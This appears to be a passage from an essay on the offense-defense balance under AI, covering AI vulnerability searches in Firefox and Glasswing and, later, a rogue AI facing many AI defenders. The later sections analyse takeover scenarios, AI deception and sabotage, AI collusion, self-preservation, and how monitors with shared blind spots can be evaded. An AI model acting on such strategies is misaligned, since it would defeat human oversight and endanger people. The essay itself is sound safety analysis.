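If discovery is too slow, the chance that a flaw stays hidden falls more slowly over time than its number of attackers grows. Most flaws attract few attacks, but the rare long-lived ones attract so many that the average number of attacks per flaw has no limit.

Equal improvements on both sides can make a manageable problem unmanageable. Cosandal and colleagues start with a crowd of attackers that grows at a rate of 0.15, a defender's discovery rate of 0.25 and spare patching capacity of 0.20, which gives an average of 34 exploits per flaw. They then assume that AI doubles the attackers' recruitment rate and the defender's discovery and patching rates. Spare patching capacity rises to 1.20, but the average number of exploits becomes infinite because the crowd now grows at 0.55, faster than the discovery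 rate of 0.50.

However, this result depends on holding θ at 0.25. If AI also doubles the speed at which attackers use a flaw and move on, the crowd grows at only 0.30, and the same formula gives about seven exploits per flaw, compared with the original 34. The infinite average also requires an unlimited supply of attackers. Cosandal and colleagues' second model, in which interest in a flaw fades, has no such threshold.

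Their budget advice is more robust because it holds for both models. If discovery and patching cost the same per unit, the defender should first buy enough patching to match the arrival of new flaws, then split the rest equally between the two. With a total capacity of 0.7 and new flaws arriving at 0.3, the defender would put 0.5 into patching and 0.2 into discovery.

### Finding flaws or responding to break-ins

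Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask when a defender can finish the job. They study attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that make a chatbot break its rules, but the mathematics is general. Suppose there are N possible attacks, testers find each unfixed one with probability at least ε in every round, and every fix works and lasts. The chance that anything remains unfixed after t rounds is at most

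N(1 − ε)^t

With 100 attacks and ε at 10 percent, the defender can expect to have fixed 90 percent of them after 22 rounds and 99 percent after 44. The defender needs 73 rounds to guarantee a 95 percent chance of having fixed all of them.

Fixing whole families of attacks is much faster than fixing attacks one by one. If each test tries one of 100 attacks at random, a defender who fixes them individually needs about 519 tests on average. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and one fix covers a family, the average drops to about 29. This is the advantage Anderson hoped to get from a better compiler. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* describes it as the main exception to the rule that attackers and defenders need the same skills, because an attacker must find a flaw, while a defender can sometimes prove mathematically that a program has no flaws of a certain kind without ever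 finding one.

The guarantee weakens if new kinds of attack keep appearing. A defender who blocks each new attack a day after it appears will eventually block every one, but on any given day a new one may still work.

Majumdar and Chavan then ask how much to spend on finding flaws beforehand and how much on responding to break-ins. Let m be the rate at which the defender finds a flaw before it is used, and μ now the rate at which he ends a break-in. The attacker gains v for each unit of time inside, finds flaws at rate r per unit of effort, and pays c for that effort. He gives up if

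m × μ ≥ vr/c

and otherwise breaks in with probability 1 − √(mμc/(vr)). Faster response deters him because it leaves him less time to profit.

In their example, vr/c is 4 and m and μ both start at 1, so the attacker has a one-half chance of getting in. The defender loses 8 for each unit of time the attacker is inside, for an expected loss of 4. If raising m costs 1.5 per unit and raising μ costs 2, deterring the attacker altogether costs at least about 3.4. The defender does better by raising m to 1.09 and μ to 1.63. The attacker then has a one-third chance of getting in, but spending and expected losses total about 3.0.

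Like the password game FlipIt, the model measures harm only by the time the attacker spends inside, so this advice doesn't suit a defender who faces immediate and permanent damage.

### Software, buildings and bodies

Searching for weaknesses favors defenders only if they can list the attack surface, or at least rule out whole classes of flaws. They must also be able to fix what they find and get the fixes to the people who need them before attackers use the flaws.

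Software makers can read every line of their own code and copy a fix to millions of machines at almost no cost. But this helps defense only if whoever finds a flaw wants it fixed. Anderson pointed out that an intelligence agency may prefer to keep a flaw for spying, especially in a small country, which has few citizens to protect and many foreigners to spy on.

Slow installation of fixes is a more common problem. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Cosandal and colleagues describe a 2026 campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents against recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. The attacker broke into a first real target in under four hours. If attackers learn of a flaw from its patch, a company that takes two weeks to install the patch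 gains little from the flaw's early discovery.

The owner of a building can list its doors, windows and deliveries, but has to pay for each repair separately, and strengthening a door at one railway station doesn't protect the next station. Attackers are also limited, because they can't test thousands of buildings overnight from a desk, and finding a weak lock in one building doesn't get them into a million others.

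Living bodies are the hardest case. Nobody designed them, so nobody has a complete list of their weaknesses or can send out a correction. A vaccine takes time to develop and test, and then health workers have to give it to people one at a time. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later work, and their second condition looks doubtful here. Measures that work against many diseases, such as cleaner indoor air and good protective equipment, are more promising because they don't require defenders to foresee the particular attack. A compiler that removes a whole class of flaws has the same advantage. When defenders search for new biological weaknesses, they can help attackers if nobody can quickly fix what they find.

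## What AI searches of software have found since 2025

Firefox, Mozilla's web browser, is the best test so far of whether a defender can fix flaws faster than attackers find them. In February 2026 Mozilla began searching Firefox's code with AI models made by Anthropic. The first, Claude Opus 4.6, led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 in April, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Techzine reports that Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in all of April, about as many as in the previous two years, according to heise online's *As many Firefox vulnerabilities closed in April*.

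Mozilla filtered out many false alarms before its staff saw them. If a test case crashed a version of Firefox built to expose memory errors, Mozilla treated the crash as strong evidence of a memory flaw. A second AI model also reviewed the first one's results. The repairs still took a lot of human work, which the open-source developer pancake estimates at roughly two months for more than 100 developers (*Myths in R2Land*, 2026).

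### Holley's argument

TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) attributes Mozilla's post to Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer. Holley argued that browser makers had only ever fought attackers to a draw. Because they could not remove every flaw, they tried to make attacks too expensive for anyone without an enormous budget. An attacker with that much money could still pay experts to spend months looking for one flaw that automated tools had missed. If a machine can find everything an expert can, the defender can find the same flaw cheaply, and the attacker loses this advantage.

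Holley added that an elite human researcher could have found everything Mythos had found. He expected this to remain true, because programs like Firefox are designed in separate parts so that people can reason about them. "The defects are finite," he wrote, and he believed defenders could now find them all.

Every program has a finite number of flaws, so the argument depends on how many are left after a search and how quickly new code adds more. In the earlier calculations, an attacker who needs only one flaw may still have good odds after the defender has fixed 90 percent of them. The odds are worse against Firefox, where an attacker usually has to combine a flaw in the code that displays web pages with another in the sandbox, the barrier around each website. Holley also acknowledged that AI-written code might become too complex for people to understand, in which case new flaws could appear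 faster than anyone finds them.

### Later Firefox releases

There is no clear sign yet that Firefox is running out of flaws for later searches to find. Firefox 159, released on 27 October 2026, fixed 167 flaws, 108 of them high severity and none critical, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). Tools from OpenAI, another AI company, helped find dozens of these, according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026), whose headline wrongly credits them with all 167. In November, OpenAI announced that a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, had found 81 previously undisclosed flaws in Firefox (EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026)).

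The drop from 271 to 167 is weak evidence of a decline. Mozilla used to group many of the memory flaws it found internally under a single CVE, an entry in the public catalog of known flaws, but now publishes each one separately. It has also released new versions more often since September, so each version covers less time. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) say in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that many recent releases contain more security fixes, and warn that CVE counts alone do not reliably measure security.

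The results of two searches can be used to estimate how many flaws remain, but only if the searches are equally thorough. Suppose the same model searched the same code twice, finding 271 flaws the first time and, after programmers had fixed those, 81 more. The second search found 30 percent as many as the first, which suggests that each search finds about 70 percent of the flaws present. The program would have started with about 387 flaws and would have about 35 left. The true number left would be higher if the remaining flaws were harder to find. The calculation doesn't work for Firefox, because the searches used different models, months apart, on code that had changed.

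pancake's own project shows why one AI search may not be enough. He maintains radare2, a tool for analyzing programs, mostly by himself and as a hobby. It has more than a million lines of code. Early in 2026 he fixed everything that OpenAI's security program, Daybreak, had found in it. In October he signed up for a scan by Anthropic, which two weeks later sent him 372 more reports. He tested them and found no false positives. An attacker with a different or newer model may likewise find what a defender's model missed.

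### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let defenders use Mythos Preview before models with similar skills became widely available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partner organizations had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. The partners mostly search their own software and publish little about what they find. Outsiders can follow only Anthropic's search of open-source software, which covered more than 1,000 projects by May.

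That search had produced 23,019 possible flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical in severity. Human reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6 percent to be real flaws, but only 62.4 percent to be high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, the people, often volunteers, who look after open-source programs. The maintainers had patched 75 of them.

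The next table covers flaws of all severities. The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures from the current version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
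| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without one tripled. Each day between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports and released about three known patches. Faghani's model predicts such a backlog when AI speeds up discovery and repair capacity does not keep up. The true backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

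Companies that repair their own code can move much faster because they don't have to find a volunteer, convince them that the flaw is real and wait until the volunteer has time to fix it. Anthropic reported in May that business customers had used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Checking the findings is another bottleneck. By November the outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws. Anthropic had already sent 1,129 unreviewed reports by 22 May to maintainers who asked for them. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a scanning service Anthropic opened in October, which regularly sends such reports to projects that join.

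### Disagreements over the count

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has been Glasswing's most persistent critic. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts only 217 fixes, while Anthropic counts 629. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and explains why the counts differ. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. The larger number is the better measure of repairs, although neither measures how many users have installed them.

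Garrity's doubts about accuracy are more convincing. Anthropic says that 94.2 percent of the findings its outside firms reviewed were real, but the firms reviewed only 17 percent of all findings. The 94.2 percent also includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analyzed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. A report can describe a real programming error that poses no danger, and maintainers may be stricter than security firms about counting such errors as vulnerabilities.

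Stenberg and pancake had such different experiences that no single accuracy rate is likely to hold for every project. Josh Aas of the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group takes a position between them in the group's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026). He writes that AI reports were mostly worthless in 2025, while those in 2026 usually describe a real bug but often misjudge how serious it is. AI models also improved on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, where their success rate rose from under 20 percent in early 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic.

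Garrity also criticizes Anthropic for the 1,654 duplicates among the 7,349 entries in its ledger, or 23 percent. The duplicates are also relevant to whether different searchers tend to find the same flaws. Garrity thinks that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix it first. The security company AISLE found and fixed a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it, according to VulnCheck. Some of the duplicates may be flaws that Anthropic's own models found twice, so 23 percent is not a reliable rate of overlap between searchers. If much of the overlap is real, defenders who fix AI findings are removing flaws that attackers would also have found, and the thousands of unpatched flaws are less secret than they appear.

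### What attackers have done with the flaws

Attackers have used very few of the published flaws that AI helped to find. VulnCheck identified 1,061 such flaws in its study of the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). The rate for all published flaws was about the same. The number of flaws known to be exploited grew 10 percent from the previous six months, while published flaws grew 45 percent. By November, Garrity had counted two exploited flaws among the 442 published ones he credited to Anthropic.

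This is good evidence that the increase in published flaws has not yet caused a similar increase in attacks. It is much weaker evidence about how AI helps attackers find flaws of their own. Researchers usually get credit for a discovery by reporting it, so VulnCheck's 1,061 flaws were mainly found by people who wanted them fixed. Criminals have no reason to disclose that they used AI, and Google's analysts recognized its part in the planned mass attack they disrupted in May only because the attackers had left signs of it in their program. The study also ended in June, a few months after the strongest models became available to defenders, and evidence of an attack often appears long after a flaw is published.

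Attackers seem to be getting faster. In VulnCheck's data, the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Some of this drop may come from the larger number of new flaws, since more of the exploited flaws would then be new even if attackers worked at the same speed.

Other measures give very different numbers. M-Trends, a report by Google's security firm Mandiant, puts the mean time to exploitation at minus seven days, according to a reader's comment on *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post by the security specialist Bruce Schneier. The mean can be negative because attackers use some flaws before a patch exists. A few very early attacks can lower a mean a lot while barely changing a median.

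In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* concluded that AI was measurably changing how quickly people find and exploit flaws, and which types they find. Garrity had written in July that the evidence so far did not justify the excitement about AI discovery. Both can be right, because attackers can exploit some flaws sooner while still ignoring nearly all the rest.

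### When a fix or a rumor is enough

Attackers can also learn from defenders' repairs. Mozilla publishes the code for its Firefox fixes before users receive the finished update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM 5.3, a Chinese AI model that anyone can download, could exploit this gap. For about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out the flaws from the published fixes and built an attack that could read any file on a victim's computer and steal saved passwords. The victim only had to load a web page. The model broke into six recent Firefox releases this way.

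This weakens Holley's argument, because the attacker no longer has to match the defender's search. He can wait for the defender to find a flaw and then race to use it. Mozilla's faster releases give him less time. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) agrees with Holley that the technology favors defenders, but only if they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

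A much vaguer clue may also be enough. Schneier's September post quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml. After hearing roughly what a security flaw was about, he found that his AI agents could locate it from that description before the public patch was available. Such a clue lets an attacker know that a flaw exists and narrows the search. If a careful AI search costs $10 per file, searching a program of 5,000 files costs $50,000, but searching only the 20 files that a rumor points to costs $200.

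The programmer Simon Willison concluded from Madhavapeddy's experience that embargoes on news of a flaw may no longer work, since a single leaked hint could start an attack. Madhavapeddy knows his own software unusually well, so an outsider might need a better hint.

### Who is left behind

Firefox users receive most updates automatically, but many other people depend on somebody to install each patch. The American cybersecurity agency CISA now recommends patching a flaw within three days if attackers are already exploiting it and it either has a high impact or is exposed to the public. According to a headline in *Infosecurity*, the credit-rating company Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. Anthropic attributes much of the harm from hacking to flaws that are already public but remain unpatched on some devices.

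AI can make organizations with old systems and few security staff less safe, even when defenders use it to find every flaw first. Suppose a company takes 90 days to install a patch. It is protected in time if attackers need 120 days to build a working attack from the patch, but it is exposed for 88 days if AI cuts that to two. Murphy and Stone worried about such organizations before models like Mythos existed.

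Volunteer maintainers can repair the code but may not have enough time. Several told Anthropic in May that they were overloaded, and some asked it to slow down. On 26 October curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws because it was receiving so many, and now asks people to post them publicly. radare2's rules call for publishing and fixing every known flaw within 24 hours, which would have given pancake less than four minutes for each of 372 reports.

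Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the company's scanning service as intended for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, not for those in the most trouble. Checking findings more carefully before reporting them might help the other projects. KIberblick runs a small AI search and confirms each finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them, compared with 12 percent for Glasswing. But careful checking limits how many flaws KIberblick can report, and a small program can choose projects whose maintainers respond.

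Old devices are worse off still, because the makers of many routers, cameras and industrial machines no longer issue updates, so finding a flaw doesn't lead to a repair. If a newer model shares the same code, attackers may even learn from its patch how to break into the old one. The owner can replace the device, disconnect it or put other defenses in front of it. Anthropic's advice in May included measures that don't depend on any particular patch, such as safer default settings, a second login check and detailed activity logs.

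### A weakness outside the code

Mythos Preview found a programming mistake in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, according to Anthropic. The mistake would have let an attacker forge the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity, and so run a fake bank site that looked genuine. wolfSSL's maintainers have since fixed it. Encryption can also fail in a way that searching for programming mistakes would not reveal.

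Cryptography usually depends on the assumption that some mathematical problem is too hard for an attacker to solve. A program can implement an encryption method without error and still be insecure because the problem is easier than everyone thought. Even if every programming mistake in Firefox were fixed, its users would be exposed if a mathematician or an AI model found a fast way to solve the problem its encryption relies on. Such a discovery would give attackers a vector that was not on the defenders' list.

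This possibility doesn't show that Holley was wrong about mistakes in a browser's code, which were his subject, but it limits what finding them all can achieve. Defenders can't count undiscovered mathematical ideas the way they can count the lines in a program.

A flaw in an encryption method would also be harder to repair than an ordinary software flaw. Both ends of a connection have to support a new method before they can use it, and old devices may never support it. If the flaw lets an attacker decrypt messages, replacing the method later won't protect messages the attacker has already recorded. The new method would probably rest on a mathematical assumption too.

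Much would depend on who found the weakness first. People who wanted to protect the internet could warn governments and begin replacing the weak method before publishing anything an attacker could use. But others with similar AI models might find the same weakness before the replacement was finished. An intelligence agency might keep the weakness for spying, as Anderson warned could happen with software flaws.

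## One rogue AI against many AI-assisted defenders

In the software searches, people chose what the AI models looked for and decided what to do with the results. A rogue AI would make both choices itself, and it could also attack by means other than software. AI researchers disagree about whether a larger number of well-behaved systems could contain it.

### Good AI against bad AI

In a January 2024 interview with TIME, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that if someone built a badly behaved AI, smarter good ones would take it down, much as police and armies deal with dangerous people. He summed up the contest as "my good AI against your bad AI". He was defending Meta's policy of letting anyone download its models, and he expected this openness to speed up progress so that "the bad guys always trail behind".

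The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if everyone could download powerful AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own powerful weapons too. That is true, but the police can still muster far more force than any one gun owner, and the law authorizes them to use it. For LeCun's comparison to hold, the good AI systems would have to be stronger than the bad one and have permission to act, not just outnumber it.

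The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that the harm a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to others. North Korea's arsenal might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today the country is a poor outcast. To simplify, Barak measures intelligence in computing power and divides it among attackers, defenders and ordinary business. Order survives as long as the defenders' share dominates the attackers'. He accepts that AI may help attackers more than defenders, but notes that this advantage is finite. He also expects the difficulty of an attack to grow faster than its size, since killing a thousand people at once is harder than killing the same number in many small attacks. He concedes that a superintelligence with no rivals could destroy humanity if it wanted to.

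A finite attacker's advantage can be enough to defeat this argument. Suppose the defenders have 100 times the rogue's resources. They can easily afford to spend $20 to stop each $1 of attack, but if it takes $200, they lose even if they spend everything they have. The argument therefore depends on the cost of stopping the attack the rogue picks, which may be far above the average.

### Bengio's and Byrnes's replies

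Besides the rogue's freedom to choose its method and prepare in secret, Bengio gives two reasons to doubt that good AI systems would win. An owner's good intentions don't guarantee that the owner's AI will behave well, so good AI systems may be scarcer than good people. A rogue might also use weapons that people avoid. Armies seldom use biological weapons, mainly because a disease can spread to the side that released it. That risk would not deter an AI set on eliminating humanity. Bengio claims only that nobody can be sure the defenders would find countermeasures in time.

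*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) adds that people may not trust even a good AI enough to let it act, and that responsible owners may be reluctant to use one aggressively. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly whatever a capable person can.) Byrnes considers drastic remedies. Governments could forcibly prevent anyone from building such systems, people could rely on a friendly AI that they could no longer correct, or they could build an enormous defense system after a first catastrophe. He thinks people are unlikely to carry out any of these.

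Byrnes also questions whether any powerful good AI would be available for defense. In *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes*, he answers LeCun that there will be none if nobody has worked out how to make a powerful AI good. He had earlier warned, in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, that researchers might discover and even publish a recipe for callous AI before they had one for friendly AI. LeCun thinks this unlikely because people will set the goals of AI systems and have no reason to make them want to dominate. They disagree about engineering, so knowing whether attackers or defenders have the advantage would not settle the question. If Byrnes is right, building more AIs for defense may only produce more rogue AIs.

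### Buterin's case for hardening the world

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has made the most detailed case for the defenders. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reprints his argument and answers it. Buterin was criticizing AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with colleagues in April 2025. In its bad ending, an AI wins the American government's trust, covers large areas with factories and solar panels, and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

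Buterin's main objection is that the rogue AI in this scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defenses hardly improve, even though AI also cures cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI could turn fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest could put sensors and air filters in buildings.

The table sets his main points beside Kokotajlo's answers.

| Buterin's argument | Kokotajlo's answer |
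|---|---|
| Other AI systems would have comparable tools and could build defenses. | The leading company would already have absorbed or beaten its rivals, and its AI would sabotage any defense that threatened its plans. |
| Software makers could find nearly all the flaws in critical systems before release. | A country with secure networks would still have to defeat the rogue's robot armies. |
| People could use their own loyal AI to resist manipulation. | In this scenario nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal. |
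| It is better to make people hard to harm than to hunt every attacker. | That is better where it works, but societies prevent murder by catching murderers, since they can't give everyone body armor. |
| A clean sweep of humanity is unlikely. | Real events would probably be messier, but humanity's position would still be grim. |

Most of these disagreements depend on whether a trustworthy AI of nearly equal strength exists when the rogue acts. Kokotajlo writes that he would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader and at least one of them had a well-behaved AI. He doubts this will happen because he expects that making an AI safe will set a company back more than three months. He thinks even a six-month lead would probably be too large for the defenders to overcome.

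Tom Davidson, a researcher who joined the discussion, disagreed about the six months because building physical infrastructure takes years. Each may be right about a different kind of attack. A rogue AI that can win with software alone might need a lead of only a few weeks, while one that must first build factories gives slower rivals time to catch up. Buterin calls the scenario and his arguments speculative, and neither he nor Kokotajlo has a test that could show who is right.

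### Surprise

Surprise lets any attacker do damage until the defenders respond, and a rogue AI that worked much faster than people could do a lot of it in that time. It might also already have legitimate access to the systems it meant to attack. If an AI writes a company's code every day, one more change attracts no attention.

The defenders' best answer is to watch more closely. Barak thinks it more important to detect dangerous uses of AI than to train models to refuse them. An attacker has to get past a refusal only once but has to escape a monitor's notice with every request. Defenders can also flag a request on weaker suspicion than they would need to refuse it. Suppose nine out of ten people who ask a certain biology question have good reasons. Refusing them all denies nine honest people an answer to stop one dangerous person, who can look elsewhere. Flagging all ten takes only the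 time to investigate them, although it also means that somebody is reading people's questions, and Barak worries about governments misusing that power.

This works only where somebody keeps records. A rogue running on stolen or rented computers sends no requests to the company that made it. Bengio points out that companies also cannot monitor models that people have downloaded, or repair them after release. But such a rogue would still need processors, electricity and money, and many attacks would also require materials and people to handle them. Whether a surprise attack succeeds depends mostly on how much of the preparation has to happen where defenders are looking. They would have many chances to notice a plan that takes a year of purchases, but almost none to notice one that takes three hours on a machine the rogue already controls.

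Leaders can also ignore a good warning, as Israel's did before October 2023, and a rogue AI advising them could encourage them to. Davidson suggested asking the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, getting a separate list from human experts, and treating a good idea missing from the AI's list as a sign of sabotage. Kokotajlo answered that people could not tell an AI with somewhat different priorities from one plotting against them, so too few would agree to act. One missing idea is weak evidence. If an honest AI would miss a given idea 20 percent of the time and a deceptive one 40 percent, one miss only doubles the odds of deception. Five misses in five independent tests would multiply the odds by 32. The check could therefore work if people repeated it routinely, but a rogue AI could defeat it by leaving out only the one project that threatened it.

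### Vector

The rogue AI's greatest advantage is that it can choose the attack vector. It can look for the kind of attack that is hardest to stop, and the defenders' total resources may then hardly matter. Bengio gives the example of a disease, which multiplies without further effort from the attacker while the defenders look for a cure.

Buterin proposes defenses that work before anyone has a cure, or even knows what the disease is. He estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of airborne infections by a factor of four, tests that detect an infection within hours could cut it by a factor of three, and generally stronger immune systems could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18. If each infected person would otherwise infect twelve others, they would then infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out.

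Those factors are guesses, and the result also depends on how many people are protected. If the measures covered only half of the contacts through which the disease spreads, each case would still infect more than six people. This kind of defense has to be in place almost everywhere before the attack begins.

People disagree about whether governments would do this in time, and both sides cite Covid-19. Barak takes the pandemic as evidence that governments can mobilize quickly and impose harsh measures when they have to. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on Buterin's post, observes that the pandemic did not lead to massive investment in defenses against the next one. Both observations are correct, but Yudkowsky's is more relevant to a rogue AI that can choose its method, because the defense has to exist before the AI chooses. If it doesn't, the AI will have found the gap before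 governments react, though a fast reaction may still save many people.

Barak also expects good AI systems to discover dangerous technologies before bad ones do, which would leave time to prepare. Good systems probably would get there first if they had most of the computing power and people used it to search for these technologies. But thousands of reported software flaws remain unpatched, which shows that defenders can discover a weakness first and still not fix it in time.

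A rogue could also combine several methods. Buterin acknowledges that his biological defenses depend on conditions outside biology. The rogue must not control all of the world's police and armies, be able to disable everyone's defenses at once by hacking, or control public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare. If the air filters, tests and emergency services all depend on one network, an attacker who takes over that network disables several layers of defense at once. Filters that work offline are safer from such an attack, though harder to update.

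### Timing

A rogue AI needs no food or wages, so it could easily wait for a holiday, a war or a power failure. But while it waited, somebody might discover it, or its owner might replace it with a newer model.

Let s be the rogue's chance of success if it attacks now, s′ its chance if it attacks next month, and q the chance that it loses the opportunity in the meantime. Waiting another month makes sense only if

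(1 − q)s′ > s

If q is 10 percent and the rogue would succeed 20 percent of the time today, it should wait only if its chance next month, s′, would be above about 22 percent. Defenders can make waiting less attractive by inspecting and replacing their systems often, which raises q, and by strengthening the world's defenses, which lowers s′. If waiting would lower its overall chance of success, the rogue has to attack with poor odds, and a failed attack would at least warn everybody.

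If people are giving AI systems more control every month, s′ rises and a rogue AI gains by waiting. The AI in Kokotajlo's scenario does not attack until it has factories and robots. The side that gains more from delay has the advantage, as Clausewitz said of armies. At present nobody can measure well which side that is, because the same progress in AI could strengthen both the defenders and a hidden rogue.

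Buterin adds that an AI in a comfortable position might not attack if the attack was very likely to fail at least partly. A covert adversary similarly doesn't cheat when the penalty for being caught is too high. The risk of failure doesn't deter an AI that expects its owner to shut it down next week anyway. Replacing AIs frequently therefore gives a rogue AI less time to prepare, but it also leaves it with less to lose by attacking.

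### Seizing power or destroying it

Clausewitz thought attackers grew weaker because they had to advance, occupy territory and supply an army among hostile people. A rogue AI seeking power would face some of these burdens. It would have to keep data centers running, replace broken chips and stop people from cutting the electricity. Until robots could do that work, it would need human labor, and it would have to guard every place it seized.

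A rogue AI could avoid most of the attacker's disadvantages by gaining control before any fighting began. In Kokotajlo's scenario, governments trust the AI and let it build up its strength. When it attacks, it already has prepared ground, supplies and the help of the authorities, which Clausewitz counted among the defender's advantages. In Kokotajlo's example, France could protect its power grid from hacking and still face a huge robot force made in American and Chinese factories. People would then have to retake territory, and by Clausewitz's argument, the rogue AI would have the advantage.

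A rogue AI that wanted only to destroy would need no garrisons or supply lines, so it would escape the exhaustion that ruined Napoleon in Russia. But one that wanted to survive would depend on power stations and the people who run and repair them, so killing those people would also destroy the AI unless machines could take over their work. This gives people some protection for now, but only against an AI that aims to survive, and it will weaken as robots improve. Bengio warns that an AI that wanted to preserve itself would have a clear incentive to get rid of humanity once robots could do the physical work.

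The defenders meet one of Clausewitz's conditions because humanity is spread over many countries, climates and islands, which gives it far more room than any army. Barak thinks it would be extremely hard to kill everyone, even with a strong advantage in attack. But Clausewitz's defender also needs enough strength left to strike back. If an attack left a hundred million people alive but without electricity, medicine or working factories, while the rogue AI kept its data centers and robots, the survivors would have no obvious way to win the war.

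### What numbers are worth

More defenders can watch more places, search more code and try more ideas. But the rogue may be numerous too, because an AI can run many copies of itself. Bengio estimates that one trained system could run as hundreds of thousands of copies at once. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems no more capable than people would be dangerous if they outnumbered people and controlled more resources. A "single" rogue may therefore be many copies that share one set of aims. The number of copies depends on how much computing power it can get, and limiting that is one of the most useful things the defenders can do.

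Having many defenders helps much less if their systems all make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 AI monitors each have a 5 percent chance of detecting an attack. If their chances are independent, at least one will detect it 99 percent of the time. If all 100 are copies of one model and miss the same attacks, the chance stays at 5 percent. With 20 copies each of five independent models, it is about 23 percent, the same as with five independent monitors.

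Buying the monitors from different companies might not make them independent. Abram Demski, another commenter on Buterin's post, argues that even thousands of AI companies would train their systems with similar methods and data. He adds that contaminated training data has already made one AI act like another. Defenders could get more independence by mixing different kinds of models with alarms that don't use AI, such as a meter that shows when a data center draws more electricity than its recorded activity would require. They would have to pay for several systems and accept that some are worse than the best one available.

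Similar AI systems might also cooperate against people. Lukas Finnveden, who took part in the same discussion, thinks that if every very capable AI were misaligned (had goals its makers did not intend), they would probably work together to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson replied that one of them might gain more by exposing the others for a reward, and that people can use laws and courts to make their promises believable. The writer Thane Ruthenis objected that people could not enforce a bargain with a superintelligence, which could betray them once it no longer needed them.

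A conspiracy of AI systems, like a human one, could be exposed by any of its members. If each of ten independent members had a 10 percent chance of informing, all ten would stay silent only about 35 percent of the time. If the ten were copies that always decided alike, the plot would stay secret 90 percent of the time. Variety among AI systems therefore makes it harder for a rogue to fool all the monitors and for several rogues to keep a secret.

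### Permission to act

Many defenders may also be slow to agree. One company might see a suspicious payment, another an unusual purchase and a third a strange program, but none would have enough evidence to act alone. Competing companies and rival governments have reasons to keep such information to themselves. A rogue AI and its copies have the same aims, so they may have much less to negotiate.

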